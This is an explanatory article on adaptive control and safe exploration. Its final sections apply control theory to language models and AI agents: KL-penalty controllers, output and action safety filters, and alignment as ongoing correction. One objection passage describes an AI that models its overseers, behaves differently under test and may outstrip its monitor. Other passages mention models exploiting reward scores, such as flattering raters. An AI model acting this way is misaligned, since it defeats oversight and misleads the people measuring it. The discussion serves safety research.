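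The robot's network weights stay fixed while it walks. Only the estimate changes, so the robot can adapt within a fraction of a second, and there is no update law whose parameters can drift. But the estimate still affects the robot's movements, which in turn affect the estimate, and the method has no Lyapunov proof that this loop is stable. The method also depends on excitation, so a robot that stands still learns little about how slippery the floor is. The estimator has learned to recognise only the kinds of variation in the simulator.

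Neural-Fly, a method for flying drones in strong wind that Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues published in 2022, stays closer to adaptive control. It represents the force of the air on the drone as

force = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …,

where the functions φ come from a neural network trained on flights in different winds. During a flight the network stays fixed, and the controller adapts only the weights w, the network's last layer. Classical MRAC can include the same kind of sum, but its designer has to choose the functions by hand.

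Adapting only the last layer makes it possible to keep using the Lyapunov argument. The force is linear in w, so an error in w enters the tracking error in the same way as the error k − k\* did above, and a suitable update can cancel it. Errors in the inner layers would enter nonlinearly, and the cancellation would fail. Adapting only the last layer is also faster because it leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. However, it requires a new version of the matching assumption, that some combination of the learned functions describes the new wind. If the wind affects the drone in a way that none of them captures, an error remains.

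### An adaptive controller beneath a learned policy

Vernade and colleagues combine the two fields differently, on the simulated Half-Cheetah. They trained a policy with soft actor-critic, and it learned to run after about 200,000 steps. They deployed it without further training. After 200,000 steps of deployment, they halved the damping in all six joints, a change that lubrication might cause. The policy's performance dropped drastically because it set the joints' torques directly, and these no longer suited the reduced friction.

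The gait was still good, however, so in the combined design the learned policy chooses a desired angle for each joint and a low-level controller converts it into a torque. With fixed low-level gains, this design matched the original policy before the change and did only slightly better than it afterwards. With an adaptive low-level controller, the robot recovered its performance.

They had to depart from textbook MRAC in several ways to get this result. They fitted a linear reference model to 200,000 steps of normal running and adapted only the gain on each joint's speed, because only the damping had changed. Larger steps caused instability, so they used a step size of 10⁻⁷, compared with 100 in their single-joint example (the units differ). They also clamped the adapted gain between −0.3 and 0.3, a simple form of projection.

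The most important change was to the error signal. When a foot hits the ground, the joint's motion changes in a way that no linear model can reproduce, so the difference between the robot and the reference model became large and uninformative. Vernade and colleagues therefore reset the reference model to the robot's state at every step and adapted to the one-step prediction error. The Lyapunov proof does not cover this version.

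The experiment shows that a learned policy can keep working without retraining when the dynamics change, if a lower layer compensates for the change. The case is favourable because the designers knew which property would change and adapted only the matching gain. A broken leg would probably require a different gait, and the low-level controller would keep tracking the old one. Vernade and colleagues present the design as an illustration and leave open whether continuing to train the policy would have worked as well.

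### Continuing to train

Continued training is more general because it can also adapt the policy to a change of task. It responds slowly, partly because it keeps using old data. In the Half-Cheetah experiment, soft actor-critic drew samples at random from a buffer of the latest 100,000 steps. If training had continued after the joints changed, data from the new joints would have made up only 1 per cent of the buffer after 1,000 steps and 10 per cent after 10,000. A smaller buffer would speed up adaptation but discard experience that is still useful.

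A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of tasks using standard methods, and the networks learned later tasks less and less well. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem, in which a network loses its skill at old tasks while learning new ones.

One cause can be seen in a single unit that outputs max(0, wx + b), a common design. Suppose its inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and earlier training has left it with w = 1 and b = −2. Its output is then zero for every input. A small change to w or b doesn't change the output, so the gradient is also zero, and gradient descent can't revive the unit when it would be useful for a later task. Dohare and colleagues proposed continual backpropagation, which regularly resets a small fraction of the least useful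 units to random values. This adds variety that gradient descent doesn't create by itself.

Classical estimators can also stop learning, for a simpler reason. If an estimator averages all past data equally, its ten-thousandth observation moves the estimate only 1/10,000 of the way toward the new value. Control engineers fix this with a forgetting factor, which multiplies the weight of old data by, say, 0.99 at each step, so that the estimate depends mainly on the last hundred steps. But if the machine then runs with little variation for a long time, the estimator loses the old information and the new data provide nothing to replace it.

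Most research avoids these problems by finishing learning before the system starts operating. The tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues concentrates on such offline methods and discusses updates during operation only where relevant.

### How fast can the environment change?

While ordinary regret compares a learner with the best fixed policy, dynamic regret compares it with the best policy for each moment:

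dynamic regret(T) = Σ [cost of the learner's policy at time t − cost of the best policy for time t].

A learner can't keep this small in every environment, so the bounds depend on how much the environment varies. Suppose the coefficient a in the one-number system changes by up to v per step, and the learner estimates it from the last n steps. Ignoring constants, random disturbances contribute 1/n to the squared error, and outdated data contribute (nv)². A longer window reduces the error from disturbances but increases the error from outdated data. The table shows the best compromise.

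| Change per step v | Best window n | Typical error in a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,710 steps | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 79 steps | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 4 steps | 0.64 |

An error of 0.14 raises the cost by only about 3 per cent. But if the true value is 1.2 and the estimate is too low by 0.64, the cost nearly triples.

The best squared error is proportional to v^(2/3). If V = vT is the total change over the run, then, as long as the errors stay small,

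dynamic regret ≈ T^(1/3)V^(2/3).

With a total change of 1 over a million steps, this gives a dynamic regret of about 100. If a changes by 0.001 at every step, V is 1,000 and the dynamic regret is about 10,000, or 0.01 per step. Running for longer doesn't reduce the regret per step, because V grows along with T. In an environment that never stops changing, a learner keeps incurring regret, and the most it can do is keep the amount per step low.

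Some changes defeat every learner. Suppose a is 2 or −2 at each step, with equal probability and regardless of the past. Whatever action u the controller chooses, the expected square of the next state is

½(2x + u)² + ½(−2x + u)² = 4x² + u².

This is at least four times the current square, so deviations grow exponentially on average. A controller that knew each value of a in advance could bring the state to zero in one step. No amount of data helps, because past values of a contain no information about the next one.

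The size of the change matters as well as its speed. If a is randomly 0.5 or −0.5, the expected square of the state falls to a quarter of its previous value at each step, even without any control. In general, when the effect of the action is known and a varies independently from step to step, a controller can keep the expected square from growing only if the variance of a is at most 1.

That variance includes only what the controller can't predict, so an extra sensor can sometimes help more than a better learning algorithm. In gain scheduling, an aircraft measures its airspeed and the surrounding air pressure, then looks up a suitable gain in a table prepared beforehand. This lets it respond to a change in the air before any tracking error appears. The MH-96 saved design work by making such tables unnecessary, but it had to detect from its own oscillations that its gain was too high.

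## Can a system explore, adapt and stay safe at the same time?

To adapt to a change, a machine needs data that only its own actions can produce. Learning calls for actions that stir the machine up, good regulation keeps it still, and safety rules out some of the most informative actions. Suppose a machine is at a deviation of 10 and moves by the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + bu(t) + w(t),

where w is a random disturbance with variance 1, and b is 1 or −1 with equal probability, so nobody knows which way the motor pushes. The expected square of the next state is x² + u² + 1. A controller that considers only the next step therefore does nothing, and never learns the sign of b. A push of 3 would add 9 to the expected square, but the controller would then misjudge the sign only about once in 740 attempts, and its next push could remove nearly the whole deviation. If there is a wall at 12, however, safety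 forbids this push, because half the time it would take the machine to about 13. A push of 1 is less dangerous, but the controller would misjudge the sign 16 per cent of the time.

### Dual control

In 1960 the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this problem dual control, because each action both steers the system and provides information about it. Bellman's exact solution includes the controller's belief about the system in the state. This is feasible in this example because the belief is a single number, the probability that b is 1. Usually the planner has to consider every observation each action might produce and the best action to take after each one. With ten actions and ten observations per step, a five-step plan has ten billion branches.

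Many practical methods instead modify the cost function to reward the controller for reducing uncertainty. In *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that the result depends heavily on the weight given to this reward, and that the reward may keep encouraging exploration when it no longer helps. Their planner, Dual-gatekeeper, generates several informative manoeuvres, each with a backup plan. It discards those it can't verify as safe and those that would exceed a budget for exploration, then picks the one that should reduce uncertainty most. If none is left, it keeps to its previous plan. They demonstrate it on a drone with unknown drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. The method assumes that the unknown quantities stay constant and that the controller receives the exact state.

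A controller may not need to explore, since model-reference adaptive control can track a target without persistent excitation. But this method only guarantees that the tracking error eventually vanishes, and the machine could still collide with a wall before then.

### A safe region that grows with the data

Much of safe reinforcement learning aims for a final policy that stays within safety limits, but *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) points out that such methods don't guarantee safety during learning. Safe exploration also requires every trial to be safe. The usual approach starts in a small region where the controller is certain to keep the system safe, then expands that region as the model of the system improves.

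Consider the system

x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where the motor can push with a force of at most 1, and the disturbance is never larger than 0.1. The engineer knows only that a is between 0.9 and 1.5. If the deviation gets too large, the motor can't bring the machine back. A region is safe if a full push keeps the machine inside it even for the highest plausible a, which requires

|x| ≤ 0.9/(a_max − 1).

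At first the region extends to 1.8. A trial that starts at x measures a to within 0.1/|x|, so a larger deviation gives a more precise measurement. In the table, the true a is 1.2, each trial starts at the edge of the region certified so far, and the disturbance happens to be zero each time.

| Trials | Highest plausible a | Certified region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | ±1.8 |
| 1 | 1.256 | ±3.52 |
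| 2 | 1.228 | ±3.94 |
| 3 | 1.225 | ±3.99 |

The region approaches ±4, although it would be ±4.5 if the engineer knew a exactly. The size of the region limits how accurately she can measure a, and that accuracy limits the size of the region. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) studies this mutual dependence in general and looks for the largest region that safe exploration can reach. In the example, repeated trials with different disturbances would close the gap between ±4 and ±4.5.

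Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, extend the idea to nonlinear systems. They start with a rough model, a Lyapunov function v and a policy that stabilises the system in a small region. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an error bar to every prediction, learns how the real system differs from the rough model. The algorithm then searches for the policy with the largest region in which v is sure to fall. At every grid point x in this region, the highest plausible value of v after the next step has to be below

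v(x) − Lτ,

where τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L limits how quickly the change in v can vary from one state to another. The algorithm tries an informative action that keeps the system inside the region, adds the result to its data and repeats the search.

The guarantee depends on error bars that contain the true dynamics everywhere with high probability, and on a correct upper bound on how steep the dynamics are. In the experiment, the algorithm improved a neural network policy for a simulated pendulum without the pendulum ever falling over. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) also combines Gaussian processes with Lyapunov functions and likewise reports only simulations.

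### Tuning a controller on real hardware

Safe Bayesian optimisation needs no model of the dynamics. It adjusts a few controller settings, such as gains, and learns from trials how performance and safety depend on them. The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It starts from a setting known to be safe. Before each new trial, it fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and considers only settings whose predicted safety score is above the limit even at the bottom of its error bar. It then tests one of these that might perform best or might show that other settings are safe.

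Schoellig and colleagues note that Bayesian optimisation needs only a few trials, so engineers can run it directly on hardware. Berkenkamp and colleagues cite an experiment that used it to tune a real quadcopter's controller safely. They add that the result is specific to one task and that the machine has to return to its starting state between trials.

The algorithm can certify a setting it has never tried only by assuming a limit on how fast the safety score changes between settings. Suppose a drone with a gain of 1 passes a wall with 6 centimetres to spare. If the algorithm assumes that the clearance changes by at most 20 centimetres per unit of gain, it will certify any gain up to 1.3. But if the true limit is 40, the drone could hit the wall at a gain of 1.15. With a cautious limit of 200, the algorithm can certify gains only up to 1.03, so if it tests gains in steps of 0.05, it can't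 try any new ones.

SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, a measure of how strongly the function varies. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that engineers currently have no way to derive such a bound from what they know. In its experiments, a bound that was too low easily led to safety violations. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice. It describes an alternative, LoSBO, which relies on a limit on the function's steepness, like the 20 centimetres in the example.

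*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that this limit is about as hard to estimate. Its algorithm deliberately overestimates the norm from data and has a safety proof. An earlier algorithm, *PACSBO* (2024), also estimates the norm from data. But trials in the explored region can't by themselves rule out a steeper slope outside it, so some assumption about the unexplored region is always needed.

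### Returning to states that worked

Learning MPC, developed by Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli, suits tasks that a machine repeats, such as driving laps of a race track. The car first drives a slow, safe lap, and the controller stores every state on that lap and the time the car took to finish from there. On the next lap, the controller plans a short way ahead, and every plan has to end in a stored state. It picks the plan with the shortest total time, which is the planned time to the stored state plus the recorded time from there to the finish. After the lap, it adds the new states and times to its store. If the car reaches a stored state in 1.8 seconds instead of 2, for example, and then drives as before, the lap is 0.2 seconds faster.

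The stored states are safe because the car has already finished a lap from each of them. With an exact model and no disturbances, provably no lap is slower than the one before. Rosolia and Borrelli also raced a small-scale car with this method, but its controller fitted the model to data from earlier laps, so the proof doesn't strictly cover that experiment.

In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019) address the case where the dynamics are unknown. They compute error bars around the whole planned trajectory and, as in a predictive safety filter, require each plan to end in a set of states known to be safe. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a pole on a cart.

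### Barrier functions that learn

A robust barrier function assumes the worst plausible value of each unknown parameter, just as the car's safety filter had to allow for ice at all times. An adaptive one also learns from data collected during operation. In 2020 Andrew Taylor and Aaron Ames combined a barrier function with an update law like the one in model-reference adaptive control. Brett Lopez and colleagues then added a margin for the largest parameter error still possible. This margin shrinks as data rule out more values. Both groups tested their designs in simulation. Their proofs assume that the unknown parameters are constant and enter the dynamics linearly.

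Brunke and colleagues describe a related adaptive controller that has flown on real quadcopters. It corrects its model with a Gaussian process, but relies on the correction only where the Gaussian process has low uncertainty.

*Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) keeps exploration safe without a filter by letting the learner choose only among feedback laws that each keep the system inside a prescribed safe set. The paper applies this method to a quadcopter. The learner can't discover a better law than the ones it is given, and the designer has to prove that each of them is safe for the real machine.

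### When a certificate expires

All these methods use old data to certify future behaviour, which is valid only if the machine stays the same. In the earlier example, the certified region after three trials was ±3.99. Suppose a new load then raises a from 1.2 to 1.4. The motor can now guarantee a return only from within ±2.25, so part of the certified region is unsafe even though the old measurements were accurate. If the machine starts at 3.9 and the motor pushes back as hard as it can, the deviation still grows to 4.46 and then to 5.24.

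Once the algorithm by Berkenkamp and colleagues certifies a state as safe, it cannot withdraw the certificate, because it keeps only the values that are consistent with every past error bar. This helps their proof for a fixed system but is dangerous if the system drifts. Adaptive controllers have the opposite weakness. They tend to overfit to the latest observations, as Brunke and colleagues note.

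A controller can at least detect a change when new data contradict the old. After the change, a trial at a deviation of 2 would show that *a* lies between 1.35 and 1.45, while the old data put it between 1.175 and 1.225. The machine can still return from a deviation of 2, but at 3.9 the controller would detect the change too late. It should therefore check its model well inside the certified region before it goes near the edge.

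The designer can also give each certificate an expiry date. If a can change by at most 0.001 per step, its highest plausible value rises by 0.001 every step until the next trial. The certified region shrinks from ±3.99 to ±2.77 after 100 steps and is back to ±1.8 after 275. The machine has to start moving inwards before the region shrinks. To maintain a larger region, the controller must keep running trials even when it performs well.

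An expiry date doesn't protect against a sudden jump. If *a* could go from 1.2 to 1.4 in a single step, the machine would always have to stay within ±2.25, unless a sensor measured the load before the machine moved.

### When no safe experiment is informative enough

In *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, Saligrama (2026) proves that some controllers can never learn enough to perform well, even if the machine doesn't change. Suppose a motor is either healthy or worn. In each round, the controller chooses a power u between 0 and 1 and earns u points. A worn motor also uses up u² of a heat reserve that starts at 1 and never recovers, and the controller fails if the reserve runs out. A healthy motor uses none. The controller can't measure the reserve. It can only tell whether the motor is worn from a sensor whose average reading is u for a worn motor and 0 for a healthy one, with noise of variance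 1.

Over 10,000 rounds, the controller could earn 10,000 points with a healthy motor. If it has to allow for the possibility that the motor is worn, it can earn at most 100, by using a power of 0.01 in every round. One round at full power would use up a worn motor's whole reserve and give a single noisy reading, which does little to distinguish an average of 1 from an average of 0. Spreading the reserve over many weaker commands yields no more information in total. The controller needs the evidence before it takes the first action that a worn motor could not survive, a step Saligrama calls commitment.

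If the chance of failure with a worn motor must stay below one in 100 million, Saligrama's bound implies that any controller loses at least 95 per cent of the reward possible with a healthy motor. If a 1 per cent chance is allowed, the loss is still about three quarters. A sensor that measured the reserve directly could remove this obstacle.

Saligrama also constructs linear systems with quadratic costs in which an unknown input direction uses up a safety margin. Regret in these systems grows in proportion to T, whereas certainty equivalence achieves √T regret when there is no such limit.

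A controller can do much better if it can repeat a safe experiment and learn from it. Suppose a car repeatedly starts 40 metres from a wall, chooses its speed and brakes fully. If its brakes are known to deliver at least 2 m/s², it can safely start at 12.6 metres a second. The controller learns more about the brakes from each stop, so if they actually deliver 5 m/s², it can raise the car's speed towards the safe limit of 20 metres a second. Regret then grows no faster than √T, apart from a logarithmic factor. This holds only if the brakes don't change and the car returns to the same starting point after each stop.

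Vernade and colleagues posed the open problem of making exploration stable, safe and efficient at once. It remains unsolved, and existing methods achieve only some of these properties, under narrow conditions. The LQR algorithms learn at the best possible rate and keep the system stable, but they don't enforce limits on the state. Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantee stability and safety and prove that exploration eventually covers what it safely can, but they don't bound the cost incurred during exploration, and their grid is practical only for a few state variables. Saligrama's braking controller is safe and efficient, but it learns only one constant and needs a reset after each trial.

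Nobody yet has a method that provides all three guarantees, under assumptions engineers can check beforehand, for a nonlinear machine that has many state variables and learns in a single run. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that most provable guarantees for unknown systems still depend on restrictive assumptions, such as dynamics without randomness or a known limit on steepness. There is also no complete test of whether such a method can exist for a given machine, because Saligrama's conditions for failure and success leave some cases undecided. If the machine drifts, the method would need a reliable limit on how fast the machine can change, which past data alone can't provide.

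## Do the tools of control carry over to language models and AI agents?

When developers fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, which maps the text so far to the next token (a word or part of a word). Developers often penalise the model for moving too far from the one they started with, and some already use a feedback control loop to adjust the penalty.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked people to choose the best of four responses and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They then fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 to maximise

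R = r − β log(π/ρ),

where r is the reward model's score for a response, π is the probability that the fine-tuned model produces it, ρ is the probability under the original model, and β is the weight of the penalty. The average of log(π/ρ) over the fine-tuned model's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. At a divergence of 6, a typical response is about 400 times as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the original. At 9, it is about 8,000 times as likely.

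Like other learned sensors, the reward model is reliable only near its training data, which is text generated by the original model. The penalty keeps the policy's output close to that text.

With the same β, different random seeds sometimes led to quite different divergences, which made runs hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted β at every step to reach a target divergence:

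e = (measured divergence − target)/target, cut off at −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β(1 + 0.1e).

Suppose the target is 6 and the measured divergence is 9. The relative error is 0.5, the cut-off reduces it to 0.2, and β rises by 2 per cent, for example from 0.1 to 0.102. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles in 35 steps. The cut-off prevents a single unusual batch from changing the penalty abruptly.

Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log space, because the relative change in β is proportional to the error. But these changes accumulate, so the controller acts much like the integral controller in Lagrangian methods and can overshoot for the same reason.

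The penalty is still common but no longer universal. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) describes it as usual in this kind of training and proposes weakening it where the original model is uncertain, so the model being trained can explore. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate weight for each training example. DAPO, a 2025 method for training reasoning models, drops the penalty because such models have to move far from their starting point. The companies behind the leading models of 2026 publish few of these settings, so outsiders can't tell how many still use an adaptive penalty.

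The controller regulates only the distance from the starting model, which is a poor measure of good behaviour. If the original model has a fault, the penalty helps preserve it. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used adaptive control but still discarded runs that ended with a divergence above 20. High values tended to go with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

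### Correcting a system that keeps changing

Larger proposals would apply control to alignment itself, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Some alignment researchers compare a system that keeps learning, or that helps to build its successors, with a spacecraft that cannot reach Mars without course corrections, however precisely it is launched. On this view, a good starting point is not enough, and developers would have to keep measuring and correcting the system as it changes.

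Suppose each round of learning increases the deviation from intended behaviour by 20 per cent. If developers halve the initial deviation, it takes only about four more rounds to reach the same size. If they instead remove 30 per cent of the deviation after each round, it changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 per round and shrinks towards zero, whatever its initial size.

Correcting a model's deviation between rounds requires sensors, such as behavioural tests and tools that interpret the model's internal activity, and actuators, such as further fine-tuning, that reliably move the model in the intended direction. Unlike most engineers, developers can pause the system between rounds, which avoids the delays that destabilise physical loops. But they can correct only the deviation they detect. Suppose the deviation would otherwise grow by 20 per cent each round. If the tests detect half of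 it and developers remove 30 per cent of what they detect, the deviation is multiplied by 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02 each round, so it still grows.

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues for applying formal control theory at every level of an AI system. He divides the system into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour to government and society. He aims to specify what a developer can measure and change at each layer, and how a change in one affects the others. For example, poor training data can undermine a filter on the model's output.

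His worked example links training to behaviour with an LQG controller, the combination of LQR and a Kalman filter. The state w is the list of the model's weights, the control input u is the training update, and a single safety score y measures the result:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise

y(t) = cᵀw(t) + noise.

The example shows how far the formalism is from real models. A single score measures only one combination of the weights. If the score is the sum of two weights, weights of 1 and 1 give the same score as weights of 5 and −3. Training noise can push the weights in directions that don't affect the score, and no filter can estimate that drift from the score. With independent noise in more than one weight, the steady-state Kalman filter that the example relies on doesn't exist. Perrier presents the example as a toy model. Real networks have billions of weights, and their behaviour depends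 nonlinearly on those weights.

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) focuses on conversations and other interactions with people. It separates values, which an AI system should pursue as far as it can, from critical needs, which it must never violate. In one example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food. A seemingly harmless instruction to take a bowl may lead the child to put a metal one in the microwave, so a safe answer would specify a microwave-safe bowl.

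They treat this as a game in which the AI tries to stay as far as possible from failure while the person responds in the worst way the designer considers plausible. This is the reachability calculation used for safety filters, with a person in place of the disturbance. As in the Simplex architecture, a monitor determines when a fallback policy takes over. If the interaction starts in a safe state, the monitor predicts correctly and people stay within the assumed range of behaviour, the AI never enters a state it would itself classify as a failure.

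The guarantee therefore doesn't cover harm that the AI fails to recognise, such as a remark that hurts someone who doesn't reply. It also depends on the range of human behaviour the designer assumes. If the designer allows for everything a person could do, almost any recipe could lead to an injury, and the filter would block most useful answers. If the designer assumes a narrow range, the guarantee wouldn't cover some real people.

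### Filters on generated text

The most direct test of reachability on language models is Karnik and Bansal's *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (2025). They use the model's internal representation of the latest token as the state. They define failure as offensive text, which they detect with a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A second network learns to predict V, the lowest safety score the text will reach if the model continues without interference. When V falls below a threshold, a filter tries small random changes to the representation and picks the one with the highest V.

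One version, used as a warning system for the model Llama2-7b, caught 98 per cent of offensive completions but also wrongly flagged 25 per cent of harmless ones. If 14 per cent of completions are offensive, as in one of the tests of this model, about six in ten warnings would be false.

The table shows how well the same version steered text when the unfiltered model would have produced something offensive. It compares this version with the better of two earlier methods for each model. Coherence is the similarity between the representations of the prompt and the response.

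| Model | Inoffensive, earlier method | Inoffensive, new filter | Coherence, earlier method | Coherence, new filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Llama2-7b | 48% | 73% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 69% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 54% | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

This is a clear improvement, but between 15 and 46 per cent of these responses were still offensive. Some of the others made little sense, such as one about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". The classifier that defined failure for the filter also scored the results, so the figures don't show whether people would find the text less offensive. Because V predicts what happens if the filter doesn't intervene, a low value doesn't show whether any available change will help.

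Filters based on barrier functions have a stronger theory. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned safety classifiers as barriers on a model's internal states. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports a proof that, under mild assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a valid barrier function for almost every choice of a language model's weights. But *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof holds for each state separately, so someone still has to check a particular model over the states it will visit.

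Their own filter keeps a minimum distance from the toxicity limit. They treat the layers of the network as successive moments in time. The filter changes the representation of the first token, while the safety score depends on the last. Its influence is therefore indirect, much as a car's brakes change its speed before they change its position. If h is the distance from the limit and 0.1 is the required margin, the filter uses the function

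log(h/(h − 0.1)).

The function is 0.4 at h = 0.3 and 2.4 at h = 0.11, and it grows without bound as h approaches the margin of 0.1. Keeping the function finite therefore keeps h above the margin.

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a toy network with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the score's median closest distance to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter and 0.08 with an ordinary barrier filter. Neither filter let the score cross the limit, but the new one breached its margin in 1.3 per cent of runs. They consider it plausible that these breaches occurred because the simulation corrected in steps, while the proof assumes continuous correction. They add that their guarantees apply to the mathematical model and its score, not to a deployed language model.

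### Filters on what agents do

Offensive text is a limited test because much of the harm an AI agent can do comes from the effects of its actions. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, trained a filter called ReGuard on simulated outcomes such as collisions and overspending. ReGuard is a small language model that reads a description of the situation, estimates whether recovery will still be possible after a proposed action, and replaces the action if not.

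When ReGuard chose every action itself in a simulated driving task, it reached the goal safely in 77 per cent of runs and failed in 19 per cent. A filter with access to the exact state succeeded in 85 per cent. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 40 per cent, though newer models may do better.

ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56 per cent of the actions after which its fallback policy failed. In a shopping task, it kept the cart within a 50-dollar budget from seven of eight starting positions, compared with five for the model it was built from and seven for GPT-4o. Eight cases are too few to rank the methods.

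The driving experiment also shows why refusal is sometimes a poor fallback. When Pandya and colleagues used a classifier that stopped the agent, fewer runs ended in failure, but no more reached the goal. Unlike the simulation, a real car at speed can't halt at any moment. Adding a recovery policy to this classifier did not help much, because the classifier looked only one action ahead and often warned too late.

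Control theory transfers most easily when a language model gives commands to a physical machine. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes barrier filters that adjust or override these commands before they reach the machine. The filter needs a model of the machine but not of the language model, just as it would with any other learned policy.

### Four objections

Engineers can describe a car's state with a few numbers, but researchers don't agree on what the state of a language model is. The exact state includes stored results for every earlier token, so it grows with the text. Karnik and Bansal keep only the representation of the latest token, but two conversations could share that representation and continue differently. Perrier points out that stochastic and robust control exist for systems that engineers know only approximately. However, robust control needs a limit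 on the error in the engineers' model of the system, and the experiments on language models don't provide one. *GenCtrl* (2026) offers a toolkit for measuring how far users can steer generative models and finds that the models' controllability is fragile. For now, a learned state can support useful warnings but not a guarantee.

Even with a good state, the controller corrects only the error it can measure. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisers mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Raters preferred these summaries even to ones written by people, perhaps because they used copying as an easy sign of accuracy. A better controller would have optimised the same flawed score more efficiently. A chat assistant trained on approval can similarly learn to flatter.

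One response is to leave a margin for error in the score, as a car's filter can for errors in its distance sensor, but nobody knows how large the gap between a classifier's score and actual harm can be. Another is to keep updating the reward model with new human judgements, much like recalibrating a sensor. Ziegler and colleagues did this during training on one summarisation task, and raters preferred the resulting policy's summaries 71 per cent of the time over those of a policy trained only on judgements of the original model's text. These updates keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes, but they can't correct a mistake that the raters keep making.

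An agent also has far more possible actions than a car. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. But a filter needs to check only the action the agent proposes and keep one fallback ready. The experiments by Pandya and colleagues only partly test this, since the driving agent chose among three steering commands. In another experiment, ReGuard gave advice in full sentences to a simulated driver, but its prompt already contained the correct manoeuvre. When ReGuard intervened only if necessary, the share of safe arrivals rose from 45 to 64 per cent, and from 26 to 42 per cent for a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice. An agent that can write and run its own programs has many more ways to cause harm, and it may have no fallback as clear as braking.

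The last objection has no close parallel in ordinary engineering. Unlike a heated room, which has no model of its thermostat, a capable AI system may have a model of its overseers and behave differently under test. The measurement error then depends on the system being measured. Perrier suggests dynamic game theory, in which the overseer plans for an adversary. But a worst-case design needs a limit on what the adversary can do, such as an aircraft's maximum thrust, and there is no comparable limit for a system that may be more capable than its monitor. Bajcsy and Fisac's game doesn't cover this case either, because it treats the person as the adversary and assumes that the AI does its best to stay safe.

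Supporters of feedback control can reply that a system that is still well aligned has little reason to resist correction, so developers should correct small deviations before they grow. This is plausible, but it means that how well aligned the system is at the start matters again, because feedback can compensate for small initial errors but perhaps not for a system that already works against its overseers.

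### Safety cases and loop gain

In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In control terms, requiring one during training adds a checkpoint to the loop, where developers measure the system and pause training until they have dealt with any problem.

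How often developers need such a checkpoint depends on how fast the system can change. Suppose a model scores 0.3 below the limit on some measure of risk, the test may be wrong by 0.1, and each stage of training can raise the risk by at most 0.05. The developers could then run four stages before testing again. But there is no established way to obtain the 0.05 figure for a frontier model, whose abilities may change abruptly. A safety case for training would need some evidence of how fast risk can rise, because a test result describes only the model tested.

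AI research is itself becoming a feedback loop, in which better AI systems speed up the research that improves them. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that such loops are not yet self-sustaining. As a claim about loop gain, this means that the gain g is below 1. If one unit of improvement leads to g further units through faster research, which lead to g² more, the total is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g).

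With g = 0.5, the loop doubles the effect of every improvement that comes from outside it, such as more chips or new ideas from people. With g = 0.8 it multiplies the effect by 5, and with g = 0.9 by 10. Progress can accelerate a great deal while g is below the threshold of 1, and a small error in the estimate of g matters more the closer g is to 1.

Longer training runs would slow this loop down without changing the threshold. Delay can destabilize a loop that corrects errors, but it only spreads the growth over more time when a loop reinforces its own progress. If g rose above 1 and stayed there, each round would bring a larger improvement than the last, so the tests and corrections between rounds would have to handle larger and larger changes.
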